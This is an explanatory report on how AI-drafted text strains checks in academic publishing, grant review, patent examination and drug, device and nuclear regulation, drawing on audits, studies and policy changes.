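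How much a reference matters depends on how the paper uses it. Citing a nonexistent study in the introduction to an experimental paper doesn't make the experiment worse. In comments to Retraction Watch, Hosseini criticized the *Lancet* audit for not separating minor references from those that function as data, according to infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). Hosseini considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations to real papers a bigger problem, and says researchers are far from being able even to detect them.

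Fabricated references matter most in review articles, because the references are the evidence and doctors often read these articles instead of the original studies. The *Lancet* team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other kinds.

A fake reference that supports nothing important can still be a sign of other problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though the moderators don't audit references. In İlter's sample, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers whose references also had unusually many other faults. Sakai and colleagues found that about 30% of the public submissions in the reviewing round linked to ACL 2025 had at least one flagged reference, compared with 18% of the papers published there,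 although only about a sixth of submissions were public and most flags are false alarms. Reviewers probably rejected papers for other reasons, without noticing the references. An editor who does notice a fake reference has a simple reason to ask the authors for their data.

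## How has AI changed grant applications?

A grant panel can't ask for the data in the same way, because most of the data don't exist yet. Its members are researchers who read proposals, usually alongside written reviews from other specialists, and recommend which to fund. They can judge whether the question is interesting and whether the method suits it, but they mostly take it on trust that the plan is feasible, that the preliminary results are real, and that the applicant devised the plan and can carry it out.

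A detailed plan used to be fair evidence of an applicant's ability, since someone who could explain at length how an experiment might go wrong had probably run similar ones. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, warns in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, can now write and submit an application. An agent can work from the applicant's papers and past winning proposals, so the application will match the applicant's expertise even if they have barely read it.

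### More applications for the same money

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research funding works, collected figures from 12 funders, including the European Research Council, the Australian Research Council and the medical charity Wellcome. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies an increase of about a third from 2024 to 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which pay researchers to work in another country.

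Discussing these figures in *Nature*, Rees and RoRI's director, James Wilsdon, wrote that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how the changes are linked to AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Wilsdon thinks AI explains a significant part of the rise, because the rise began soon after ChatGPT's launch. But most of the rise came in 2025, more than two years after the launch. Better tools or other events that year could explain the delay.

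The two largest European surges have good explanations other than AI. Science Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that proposals to the Marie Curie scheme rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, and that the European Commission attributes the rise to applicants from outside the EU. The EU had been advertising the fellowships worldwide while the United States cut science funding. Applications for the ERC's Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, rose from 4,807 to 7,710 in the call that closed in October 2026. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the ERC had just opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their PhD, instead of two to seven. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) also reports a 37%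 rise between 2024 and 2026 in applications for Advanced Grants. The eligibility change can't explain that rise, because Advanced Grants go to established researchers.

People who need a grant also apply more often when grants are harder to win. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, received over 80% more applications than seven years earlier while awarding half as many grants, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Each application's chance of success therefore fell by more than 70%.

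The most direct evidence of AI's role comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. NIH (2025) says that AI tools have enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, but it doesn't say how many researchers did this.

### Do proposals with AI text win more often?

Unfunded proposals are normally confidential, so most studies cover only funded ones. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every proposal that two large American universities had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025, about 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to NSF. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite grant abstracts from 2021, identified the words that distinguished the rewritten versions from the originals, and used those words to estimate how much of each later abstract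 a language model had modified.

In comparisons of proposals by the same researcher, an NIH proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about four percentage points more likely to win funding than one at the 25th. There was no significant difference at NSF.

They also measured how far each abstract was from the work the agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts from most conventional to most distinctive. Among funded projects that started between 2023 and 2025, the same difference in AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five places out of 100 at NSF and four at NIH. Style alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because GPT-3.5's rewriting of the 2021 abstracts hardly changed their ranking. NIH projects with more AI text produced about 5% more papers, but without a significant increase in highly cited ones.

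These findings do not show that chatbots make research more conventional, because researchers may use them more for routine projects, which NIH reviewers may prefer anyway. Qian said in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) that the team could only speculate about why NIH differed. The study covers only abstracts, and its unfunded proposals come from only two universities.

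AI use is also becoming harder to measure. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, tracked 68 words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. In 2026 the frequency fell well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but kept rising at NIH. The declines may mean that researchers are using AI less, that newer models have stopped using these words, or that applicants have learned to delete them.

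Neither study checked for false statements, and there doesn't seem to be a published count of invented pilot results in grant applications. Invented results would be hard to detect because rivals rarely see the application, and if the project later fails, the failure looks much like ordinary bad luck.

### When every proposal reads well

AI can damage a grant competition even if no proposal contains a false statement, because it can make good and mediocre proposals look alike. A fabricated case in a court filing, by contrast, is a false statement that an opponent can point out.

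Reviewers score Marie Curie proposals out of 100, and a proposal needs 70 to be eligible for funding. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a preprint by Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula, reports that only about 5% scored below 70 in the latest round, compared with about 20% in earlier years. The scheme funded 1,610 projects, and another 9,847 proposals scored 85 or more but were not funded, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026). So 68% of assessed proposals scored at least 85. In the main part of the scheme, the lowest funded score was between 95 and 97 in every field.

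The cut-off was high partly because more proposals were competing for a fixed budget. The shrinking share of low scores is better evidence that scores are bunching, though a change in who applied could have contributed.

The reviewers' comments suggest how AI might have raised the scores. *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*, by the programme's German contact point, NKS MSC, lists common criticisms, including a vague training plan, missing details about data sharing, no figures for the expected impact, and no explanation of why gender was irrelevant to the project. A chatbot that has the scoring criteria can fill all of these gaps in minutes without improving the research.

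Reviewers disagreed a good deal even when proposals differed more from one another. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 British applications and found an average correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For panel members it was 0.38. *Silicon Reviewers*, by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, estimates that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers.

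In this invented example, reviewers disagree as much as before, but the scores are closer together. A funder has nine grants and 90 proposals, nine excellent and 81 ordinary. Luck with reviewers adds four points to a third of each group and takes four points from another third. Without luck, an excellent proposal would have scored 90 and an ordinary one 80 before chatbots. Chatbots improve the writing so much that those scores become 96 and 94.

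| | Unlucky third | Middle third | Lucky third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: excellent | 86 | 90 | 94 |
| Before: ordinary | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| After: excellent | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| After: ordinary | 90 | 94 | 98 |

Before AI, every excellent proposal outscored every ordinary one despite the luck involved in scoring, so all nine grants went to excellent projects. With AI, three excellent proposals score 100 and win. The other six grants go to some of the 27 ordinary proposals tied at 98, and the remaining six excellent projects get nothing. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the gap they have to detect between excellent and ordinary proposals has shrunk from ten points to two.

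The real loss of information may be smaller. Some of the old gap in scores had nothing to do with research, because rich universities already employed people to polish applications. If chatbots give everyone else the same help, the scores will reflect less of that unfair advantage.

The wasted time is harder to dismiss. If three reviewers each spend two hours on a Marie Curie proposal (also an invented figure), the 2025 round took about 39,000 more hours to review than the previous one and produced slightly fewer grants. Munger argues in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that improving applications is a zero-sum game. A better application mostly takes money from another applicant, whereas a better paper at least benefits its readers. The damage formula used earlier doesn't capture any of this because it counts only errors.

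### Limits and bans

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year. The rule is easy to enforce and stops anyone from sending 40. But NIH says the limit will affect relatively few people, so it can't do much about a general rise in applications. If 10,000 researchers each send two applications instead of one, the total doubles and nobody reaches the limit.

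The ERC took a stricter approach in April 2026, when its president, Maria Leptin, announced longer waits for unsuccessful applicants, citing pressure on reviewers (Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*). Some panels had more than 250 proposals to assess. Researchers objected, and 13 days later the ERC relaxed some of the changes (ERC (2026)). The 60% jump in Starting Grant applications came that October. Waiting periods are a problem for research on current events. Munger, whose own ERC bid failed, had proposed studying political influencers just before the 2024 American election and says the proposal is now out of date. He admits he is bitter about it.

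NIH also won't consider applications "substantially developed by AI". If it detects AI after making an award, it can withhold money, end the grant or refer the case for a misconduct investigation. The University of California, San Francisco, passes this risk to its researchers by making them certify that AI did not substantially develop the application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. NSF instead encourages applicants to disclose AI use.

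Rees and Wilsdon think bans cannot be enforced, and Rees says AI detection produces many false positives. The shifts in Naser's word counts support their view, at least for detectors that rely on vocabulary. If AI text does raise the chance of winning at NIH, a weakly enforced ban also puts applicants who obey it at a disadvantage.

Reviewers face tighter rules than most applicants. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reminds them that they may not use AI for their critiques, and ERC (2026) forbids them even to use it to summarise a proposal. The ERC has good reasons, including confidentiality, but the result is that AI speeds up writing proposals without speeding up reviewing them.

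### Drawing lots

Several funders now decide some applications by lottery. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on reporting by *Nature*, describes their results at length. Since 2022 the Swiss National Science Foundation has treated each proposal's rank as a range. If the range crosses the line between funding and rejection, the panel may draw lots.

In the invented example, drawing lots among the 27 proposals tied at 98 would lose nothing, because choosing between them was already guesswork. Drawing lots among all 30 top scorers would be worse, since on average it would fund one excellent project instead of three. A lottery therefore works best when limited to proposals that reviewers can't tell apart.

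The British Academy draws lots among all the applications that pass a quality threshold. Applications rose by about 70%, and the share from Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%. A Hamburg foundation held a draw before review to decide who could submit a full application. Women's share of the grants rose from 38% to about 47%, and the estimated cost of assessment fell by 68%. A draw before review saves work because most applicants never write a full proposal, but it is as likely to reject excellent ideas as weak ones.

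Critics object that lotteries can't take account of how a project fits with existing knowledge, and that taxpayers may dislike them. Munger raises the more practical problem that a lottery rewards people for submitting more applications. The British Academy's 70% fits Munger's argument, though AI or a friendlier process could also explain it. Combining a lottery with a limit on applications would remove much of the incentive.

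### Other reviewers, other evidence

UKRI is expanding a system in which applicants review one another's proposals, after trials it calls promising. Unlike a fixed panel, this system gains reviewers as the number of applications grows. But applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and some will have a chatbot do their reviews, as hundreds of authors reviewing for ICML did.

CRANE, which ran a cybersecurity call with UKRI money, used AI to reject half the applications before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, it agreed to reassess them all, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026), also in Times Higher Education.

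Yusuf's tests suggest a smaller role for AI. The best of six open models agreed with individual reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another (0.19 against 0.24), but it agreed with panel members much less than they agreed with one another (0.14 against 0.38). Yusuf thinks such models might help to pick out the weakest proposals. Stronger models may do better, but matching the agreement among individual reviewers is a weak test because they rarely agree.

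UKRI also plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards. Panels can no longer tell from a written application whether the applicant understands the plan. An interview tests this, but it takes panel time, which funders are already short of.

Rees and Wilsdon would rather give less weight to the proposal and more to the applicants' previous work, using AI to compare their records with what they promise. A record takes years to build and is harder to fake than a plan, although it consists largely of papers, which AI has also made easier to write. RoRI acknowledges that such systems could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded and disadvantage early-career researchers and emerging fields.

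Established fields have a similar advantage under the present system. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine one researcher proposing to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers and another proposing to study a popular English-language system. The second researcher already has data and preliminary results, so a panel can reasonably judge that project more feasible. If panels keep deciding that way, nobody collects the data that would make the first project feasible.

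## How exposed are patent offices?

Like a grant panel, a patent office can reward people for experiments they haven't done. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years from filing. In return, the owner must publish a description clear enough for a skilled person in the field to make the invention work.

### What an examiner does

An application contains a description, often with worked examples, and a list of claims, which define what the owner may stop others from doing. The examiner reads the application and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, articles and products. If the prior art discloses a claimed invention or makes it obvious, the examiner rejects the claim in a letter called an office action. The applicant replies with arguments or narrower claims, and this exchange usually repeats at least once.

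In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) estimated that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) spent an average of 18 hours on each application, spread over two to three years. The time ranged from eight hours in some fields to 32 in others. No opponent takes part, so the examiner has to both argue against the application and judge it.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received 475,223 applications in 2025 and had 837,928 waiting, about 21 months' worth at that rate, according to *PatRe* (2026), a test of AI on examination tasks. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the USPTO can't sustain its plans for cutting the backlog if examiners keep leaving and the strain on staff continues, according to *GAO Report* (Brachmann, 2026).

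Patent examiners can check novelty fairly well because they don't rely only on the applicant for prior art. They have no laboratory, so they can't check whether an experiment took place or gave the stated result. They can object if a claim contradicts known science, but they have no reason to object to a false result that sounds plausible.

### Experiments that nobody ran

US rules let patent applicants describe experiments they haven't run, with predicted results, if they avoid the past tense. A lawyer would recognize these results as imaginary, but other readers might not. *Science Fiction* (Freilich and Ouellette, 2019) quotes a patent in which a 46-year-old woman with shoulder pain receives botulinum toxin and feels substantially better within a week. The present tense suggests that the patient is probably hypothetical.

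An estimated 17% of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents are predictions of this kind, and almost a quarter of the patents contain at least one. Few scientists know the rule about tenses. Freilich checked 100 patents that contained only predicted examples and had been cited in a scientific article or book for a specific point. In 99 cases, the citation didn't make clear that the result was a prediction. Freilich (2019) argues that such examples can also discourage others from running the real experiment, even after the patent expires and even if the prediction was wrong.

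AI makes it much easier to write patent examples that predict results. These predictions are lawful, but if a chatbot puts one in the past tense, the application falsely presents it as an actual result. The applicant has to notice the error before filing, because later corrections may count as new matter, which the rules forbid.

In Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, three Stanford-affiliated researchers tested how convincing the results can be by asking ChatGPT-4o and two specialist patent-drafting tools to describe four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two already existed, and the tools generally described them well enough for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, though with some errors. The other two were unsolved problems. None of the tools found a workable solution, but they still wrote credible descriptions.

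One of the researchers, Victoria Fang, used to be a patent examiner and says the descriptions were often good enough to pass an examiner's scrutiny. Her judgment is informed, but it covers only four technologies in one field and doesn't show how examiners handled real applications. The tools are also old by now. Newer ones may solve more problems, but their mistakes will probably be harder to spot.

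Examiners should find it easier to catch sloppy drafting. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared 80 AI-drafted patents with 80 written by people. The AI drafts had more mismatches between text and drawings and more faulty cross-references, while the human ones mostly had typos. The researchers work for Patsnap, which sells patent software. But AI drafts may be getting less sloppy. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI drafts in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, though that preference doesn't show that the experiments described in a draft took place.

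### What the signer promises

Two American rules are supposed to make up for what examiners can't check. Under 37 CFR 1.56, inventors, their attorneys and others closely involved owe the office a duty of candour and must disclose everything they know that is material to whether the claims deserve a patent. Under 37 CFR 11.18, anyone who submits a paper to the office certifies that they believe it is true and have made a reasonable inquiry. The second rule matters more for AI errors, because the first covers only what people know, and someone who never checked a chatbot's draft doesn't know what is wrong with it.

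USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) applies the office's existing rules to AI. Applicants may use AI and generally don't have to disclose it, but a person must review every paper, and trusting the tool to be accurate doesn't count as a reasonable inquiry. The office can strike out a paper that breaks the rules, end the proceedings or refer the practitioner for discipline. The office also explains that the duty of candour lets it accept some statements as true without investigating them.

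The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's guidance on AI was still in effect in February 2026, according to an update to Werner (2024), *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI*. Under newer inventorship guidance, examiners are told to presume that applicants have named the right inventors and not to apply special scrutiny merely because AI was involved, according to Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance*.

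The European Patent Office (EPO) imposes no general duty of candour like the American one. Its examination guidelines hold parties responsible for what they file, whether or not AI helped to write it. *Use of AI in the patent industry* (Hughes, 2025) reports that epi, the professional body for European patent attorneys, likewise tells members that they can't use AI as an excuse for errors.

The EPO is stricter than the US patent office about imaginary experiments. In a 2002 decision that Freilich and Ouellette cite, one of its appeal boards held that patent owners who rely on a hypothetical protocol must prove that it works. Canada, Japan and China are also more sceptical. But companies often file the same application in several countries, and a translator can easily lose the distinction between "is heated" and "was heated".

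### Rational ignorance

Lemley's paper, the best-known defence of light examination, applies the earlier cost argument to patents. Lemley argues that the office is "rationally ignorant" of whether its patents are valid, because so few of them ever matter. Owners take only about 2% of patents to court and license perhaps another 3.5% for royalties. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees.

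Lemley then estimated the effect of giving examiners 36 hours instead of 18. At 2001 prices, the annual cost of obtaining patents would rise from $4.33 billion to $5.85 billion, mostly through higher fees and more legal work. If the extra hours stopped a tenth of patents from issuing, they would save a tenth of the $2.62 billion spent each year on litigation and licensing. So the country would spend an extra $1.52 billion a year to save $262 million.

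Cheap AI drafting doesn't by itself overturn this calculation. The table varies one assumption at a time, and every row after the first two is a new calculation from Lemley's figures.

| Assumption | Extra cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lemley's main estimate | $1.52 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Extra hours stop 46% of patents, the share that courts found invalid when they ruled on validity | $1.52 billion | $1.21 billion |
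| Extra hours stop 20% of patents, because AI has let in more bad applications | $1.52 billion | $0.52 billion |
| Applications double, and owners assert the new patents as often as the old | $3.04 billion | $0.52 billion |
| Applications double, but nobody asserts the new patents | $3.04 billion | $0.26 billion |
| AI makes the extra examination 90% cheaper | $0.15 billion | $0.26 billion |

Only the last change reverses the result. The extra examination pays for itself once its cost falls by about 83%, and a fall that large is conceivable for searching prior art and answering routine rejections. Extra examination is less useful against invented experiments, because an examiner with 36 hours still has no laboratory in which to repeat them.

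Lemley's calculation also includes little besides legal costs. A patent that nobody litigates can still do harm by scaring researchers away from a field, and Lisa Ouellette and her colleagues worry that patents on things that don't work will block the people who later make them work. Lemley's view that unasserted patents did very little harm was easier to accept when a lawyer charged thousands of dollars to write each one.

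Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges disputed the argument that courts will sort out the patents that matter. They concluded that patent owners and challengers often have very unequal incentives (quoted in IPBiz, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004). A company that defeats a bad patent also frees its competitors from it, so it may prefer to pay for a licence. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Wasserman and Frakes redid the calculation with newer data and concluded that more examination time would be worth the money.

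### Too many references, and false ones

Applicants list the prior art they know about on a form called an information disclosure statement. *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (Akopyan, 2026) points out that a conversation with an AI can create a duty to disclose if it turns up relevant information. But AI tools can also fill the form with far more references than anyone needs. If an applicant lists 200 and the examiner spends three minutes on each, that takes ten of the 18 hours. The USPTO therefore expects the signer to read every reference and remove the irrelevant ones.

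AI can also create the prior art. The law firm Purdy Lucey's *Patents in the Age of AI* reports that some companies publish large libraries of AI-generated compounds, often with little testing, to stop others from patenting them. US examiners may presume that a published document explains how to make what it describes, and the applicant has to show that it doesn't. Someone who spent years making a compound work could therefore be refused a patent because a company had already published it untested. Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, expect AI to increase both wrong refusals of this kind and wrongly granted patents. Wrong refusals should be easier to notice than wrong grants, because the applicant has a reason to challenge the reference.

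Invented references in replies to office actions are probably less dangerous, because the examiner chose the documents under discussion and can check them again. The law firm Knobbe Martens warns about subtler errors, such as an AI summary that misstates what an earlier patent teaches. A hurried examiner might accept such an error, which would then remain on the public record, where a competitor's lawyers could find it.

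### Few incidents and little detection

There are very few documented cases of AI errors in patent filings. Hughes found an Australian application, AU2023233168A1, whose background section contains the phrase "As of my last knowledge update in September 2021", evidently written by a chatbot. Hughes also lists older mistakes made by people, including a granted US patent that contains an attorney's apology to a partner for working late, which suggests that people don't always read these documents closely.

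The USPTO issued its first disciplinary order based on AI errors in August 2026 (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). The order publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney, but the errors were in a court filing, a chart explaining terms in two patents on ammunition magazines. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that the chart cited the patents' descriptions 22 times and the record of their examination 26 times, and that only two of the 48 citations were real. The attorney had asked the AI to check its own work and then gave the results to a second AI. Both missed the errors, but the opposing lawyer noticed them. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) discusses why the second tool didn't help.

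Two other USPTO actions aren't evidence of AI errors in patent applications. In March 2025 the office reprimanded an attorney and ordered them to take two courses on AI, but that was a trademark matter, and according to IP Ethics Law's *The Citation Snafu*, it is unclear whether the attorney had used AI. The office has terminated over 3,800 patent applications for rule violations since October 2024, according to USPTO's *Mitigating fraud and misrepresentations in patent proceedings*. It attributes these terminations to its search for unauthorised representatives and doesn't mention false content.

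The record contains almost no AI-invented experiments, but it would look much the same if a thousand patents contained them. At Lemley's rates, owners would take about 20 of those patents to court, and at most two would reach trial. The defendants might well challenge those two with earlier publications and never question the experiments. It is also too soon to expect many lawsuits, because an application drafted with ChatGPT in 2023 may only just have become a patent, and owners seldom sue immediately.

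Some of the silence probably reflects a lack of harm, because most patents are never used. One could find out how much by asking the owners of a random sample of recent chemistry patents for their laboratory records. There doesn't seem to be a published audit of this kind.

### Proving deceit

Even if a court case reveals that an experiment was invented, the owner may keep the patent. American courts can refuse to enforce an entire patent if the applicant deceived the patent office, which is called "inequitable conduct". But in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the appeals court for patent cases made this much harder to prove.

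A challenger now needs clear and convincing evidence that the office would have refused the claim if it had known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive it. Intent to deceive must be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence, and gross negligence isn't enough. The court excuses challengers from the first requirement in cases of flagrant misconduct, such as knowingly filing a false affidavit. It made the standard stricter partly because attorneys who feared being accused of deceit were sending examiners too many marginal references, a problem that AI could now make worse.

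The law firm Knobbe Martens describes findings that an applicant deliberately deceived the patent office as relatively rare. An applicant who believed a chatbot's invented result should be safe from such a finding. A challenger can still argue that the patent is invalid because its description doesn't enable anyone to make the invention. That argument requires no proof of intent, but the challenger may have to do the experiments.

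### Making applicants show more

Ouellette and her colleagues don't think human review of AI drafts will be enough, and they don't blame the drafting tools, which could make patents affordable for more people. They propose five changes:

- Inventors should have to make at least one version of the invention work before filing, or meet a stricter standard of disclosure.
- Examiners should get better training and examples of inadequate descriptions.
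- Outside experts should help to review highly technical applications.
- Offices should use AI to pick out doubtful descriptions for closer reading.
- Challengers should have more than the present nine months to contest a patent's disclosure.

Of these reforms, requiring a prototype would change the most. It would hurt small inventors who need a patent to raise the money to build one, and the office would still have to take the applicant's word that the prototype worked. But applicants who falsely say they have built a device must know they are lying, which would make deceit much easier to prove under *Therasense*. Outside experts could recognise bad physics, but they would be no better than examiners at noticing that a sensible experiment was never run. A longer window for challenging patents would help with errors that take years to surface, provided that someone cares enough to pay for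 a challenge.

Freilich and Ouellette earlier made a more modest proposal, that applicants put a heading such as "hypothetical experiment" above any result they had only predicted. Patent attorneys they interviewed agreed that a labelled prediction would give protection as strong as an unlabelled one. Labelling would also require whoever signs an AI-drafted application to find out which of its experiments took place.

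## What do regulators take on trust?

Unlike a patent examiner, a drug regulator can ask for the raw results of an experiment and inspect the site where it was done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both before it approves a new drug. Regulators check other filings less closely. For many medical devices, reactors and construction projects, they start from a summary or analysis that the company or its contractor wrote. When an agency invites public comments on a proposed rule, it usually doesn't check that the commenters exist.

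### Drug trials: the data and a few visits

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the FDA its own report and data on each patient in its main trials. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and sometimes disagree with the company. European regulators have traditionally relied on the company's analysis, although the European Medicines Agency began a pilot in 2022 to examine patient data itself.

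If a chatbot puts a wrong number in a drug company's summary of a trial, FDA reviewers have a good chance of noticing, because they can compare the summary with the data. But rerunning an analysis can't show that the patients existed. To check that, the FDA sends inspectors to some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial, where they compare the data with medical records. In 2007 a government inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over six years. The figure is old, but no agency could afford to visit most sites.

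Suppose a trial has 100 sites, one of which invented its patients, and inspectors visit four. If they choose at random, they have a 4% chance of visiting the bad one. If ten sites invented patients, the chance of visiting at least one is about 35%. The FDA's chances should be better, because it favours sites that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results.

Language models could make invented results look less unusual. In 2023 Italian eye researchers had GPT-4 invent data for a trial of two corneal operations with hundreds of patients. The data favoured one operation, contrary to the real evidence. Two specialists who examined the data for *Nature* found that some patients' names didn't match their sex, that eye measurements before and after surgery were unrelated, and that suspiciously many ages ended in 7 or 8. The forgery was poor, but a forger who knows about these tests can ask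 a newer model for data that pass them.

### Devices and hired laboratories

Roughly 3,000 medical devices a year reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most of these applications contain no clinical trial and rely mainly on laboratory tests, such as whether a material irritates skin. Manufacturers often hire an outside laboratory to run the tests, and the FDA reads the laboratory's report, usually without visiting the laboratory.

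In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that it was receiving a growing amount of unreliable data from outside laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some of the data were fabricated, and some duplicated results from other companies' applications. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would reject all data from two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, until they fixed the problems. Some of the device makers that signed the applications may have known no more about the tests than the FDA did.

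The FDA didn't blame AI for any of this. A regulator can catch this kind of fraud because the copied results are identical to results in another file, and a reviewer who has both files can match them. But a language model can produce different numbers each time, which leaves the reviewer nothing to match.

### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

The FDA has seen an "exponential increase" in AI use in drug development and regulatory submissions, according to Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025). Its response was *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft that covers models producing information about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, lists the problems behind it, beginning with variation in the data that developers use to train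 models. The draft asks a company to follow seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the "context of use", meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence the company will use alongside it.
3. Rate the risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model can be trusted in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
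7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the job.

The risk rating combines how much the answer depends on the model with how bad a wrong answer would be. In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction and a model alone decides which patients must stay in hospital for monitoring after a dose, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how much liquid is in each vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also hurt someone, but the factory separately measures a sample of vials before release, so the risk is lower. A company whose model fails at step seven can add other evidence, which makes the decision depend less on the model.

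This is a sensible way to think about AI evidence. Like the damage formula used earlier, it considers both harm and the chance that someone else catches the error. But it leaves the company to do most of the assessment, so the report from step six is one more submission that the FDA has to decide how far to believe.

According to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from FDA's draft guidance on use of AI* (2025), the framework doesn't cover drug discovery. It also doesn't cover AI that a company uses for efficiency, including to write the submission, provided that this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition is hard to apply, because a company can't know that a chatbot's draft hasn't misreported a study until somebody has checked the draft against the study.

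In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. The principles again call for a defined context of use and testing in proportion to risk. They also call for companies to document where their data came from, but they set no error limits.

### Nuclear safety documents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. It can't test a reactor that nobody has built, so it studies the applicant's safety analysis and asks questions. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor projects and found that formal requests for information and audits dominate the exchange between the NRC and applicants. This is much closer scrutiny than a 510(k) medical device application gets.

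Review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also slow and expensive. Dave puts the cost of approval for NuScale, which designs small reactors, at $500 million over seven years. A presidential order now calls for approval within a year and a half, and an industry research body has suggested a cost of $10 million. With about a fifth of the time, the NRC will presumably ask fewer questions unless its staff or tools improve greatly.

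Developers hope AI will do much of the writing. In a demonstration for the Department of Energy, a tool from the company Everstar turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. A team would normally take four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert reviewer found the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The Department of Energy, which wants faster licensing, presents the trial as a success.

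The saving is smaller than it sounds because somebody still has to check the draft. At 15 minutes a page, an illustrative figure, checking 208 pages would take 52 hours. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a similar trial in which the tool drew its facts from a controlled engineering database, which should prevent many invented details. Experts again judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft, but that judgment doesn't show how many errors it contains.

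*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025), another government-funded study, from the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, tested models on the operating limits that a plant must obey, which engineers consult when they ask to amend a licence. The models were accurate, but small changes in the wording of a question could produce wrong answers, and an engineer who asked only once would not see the answer change.

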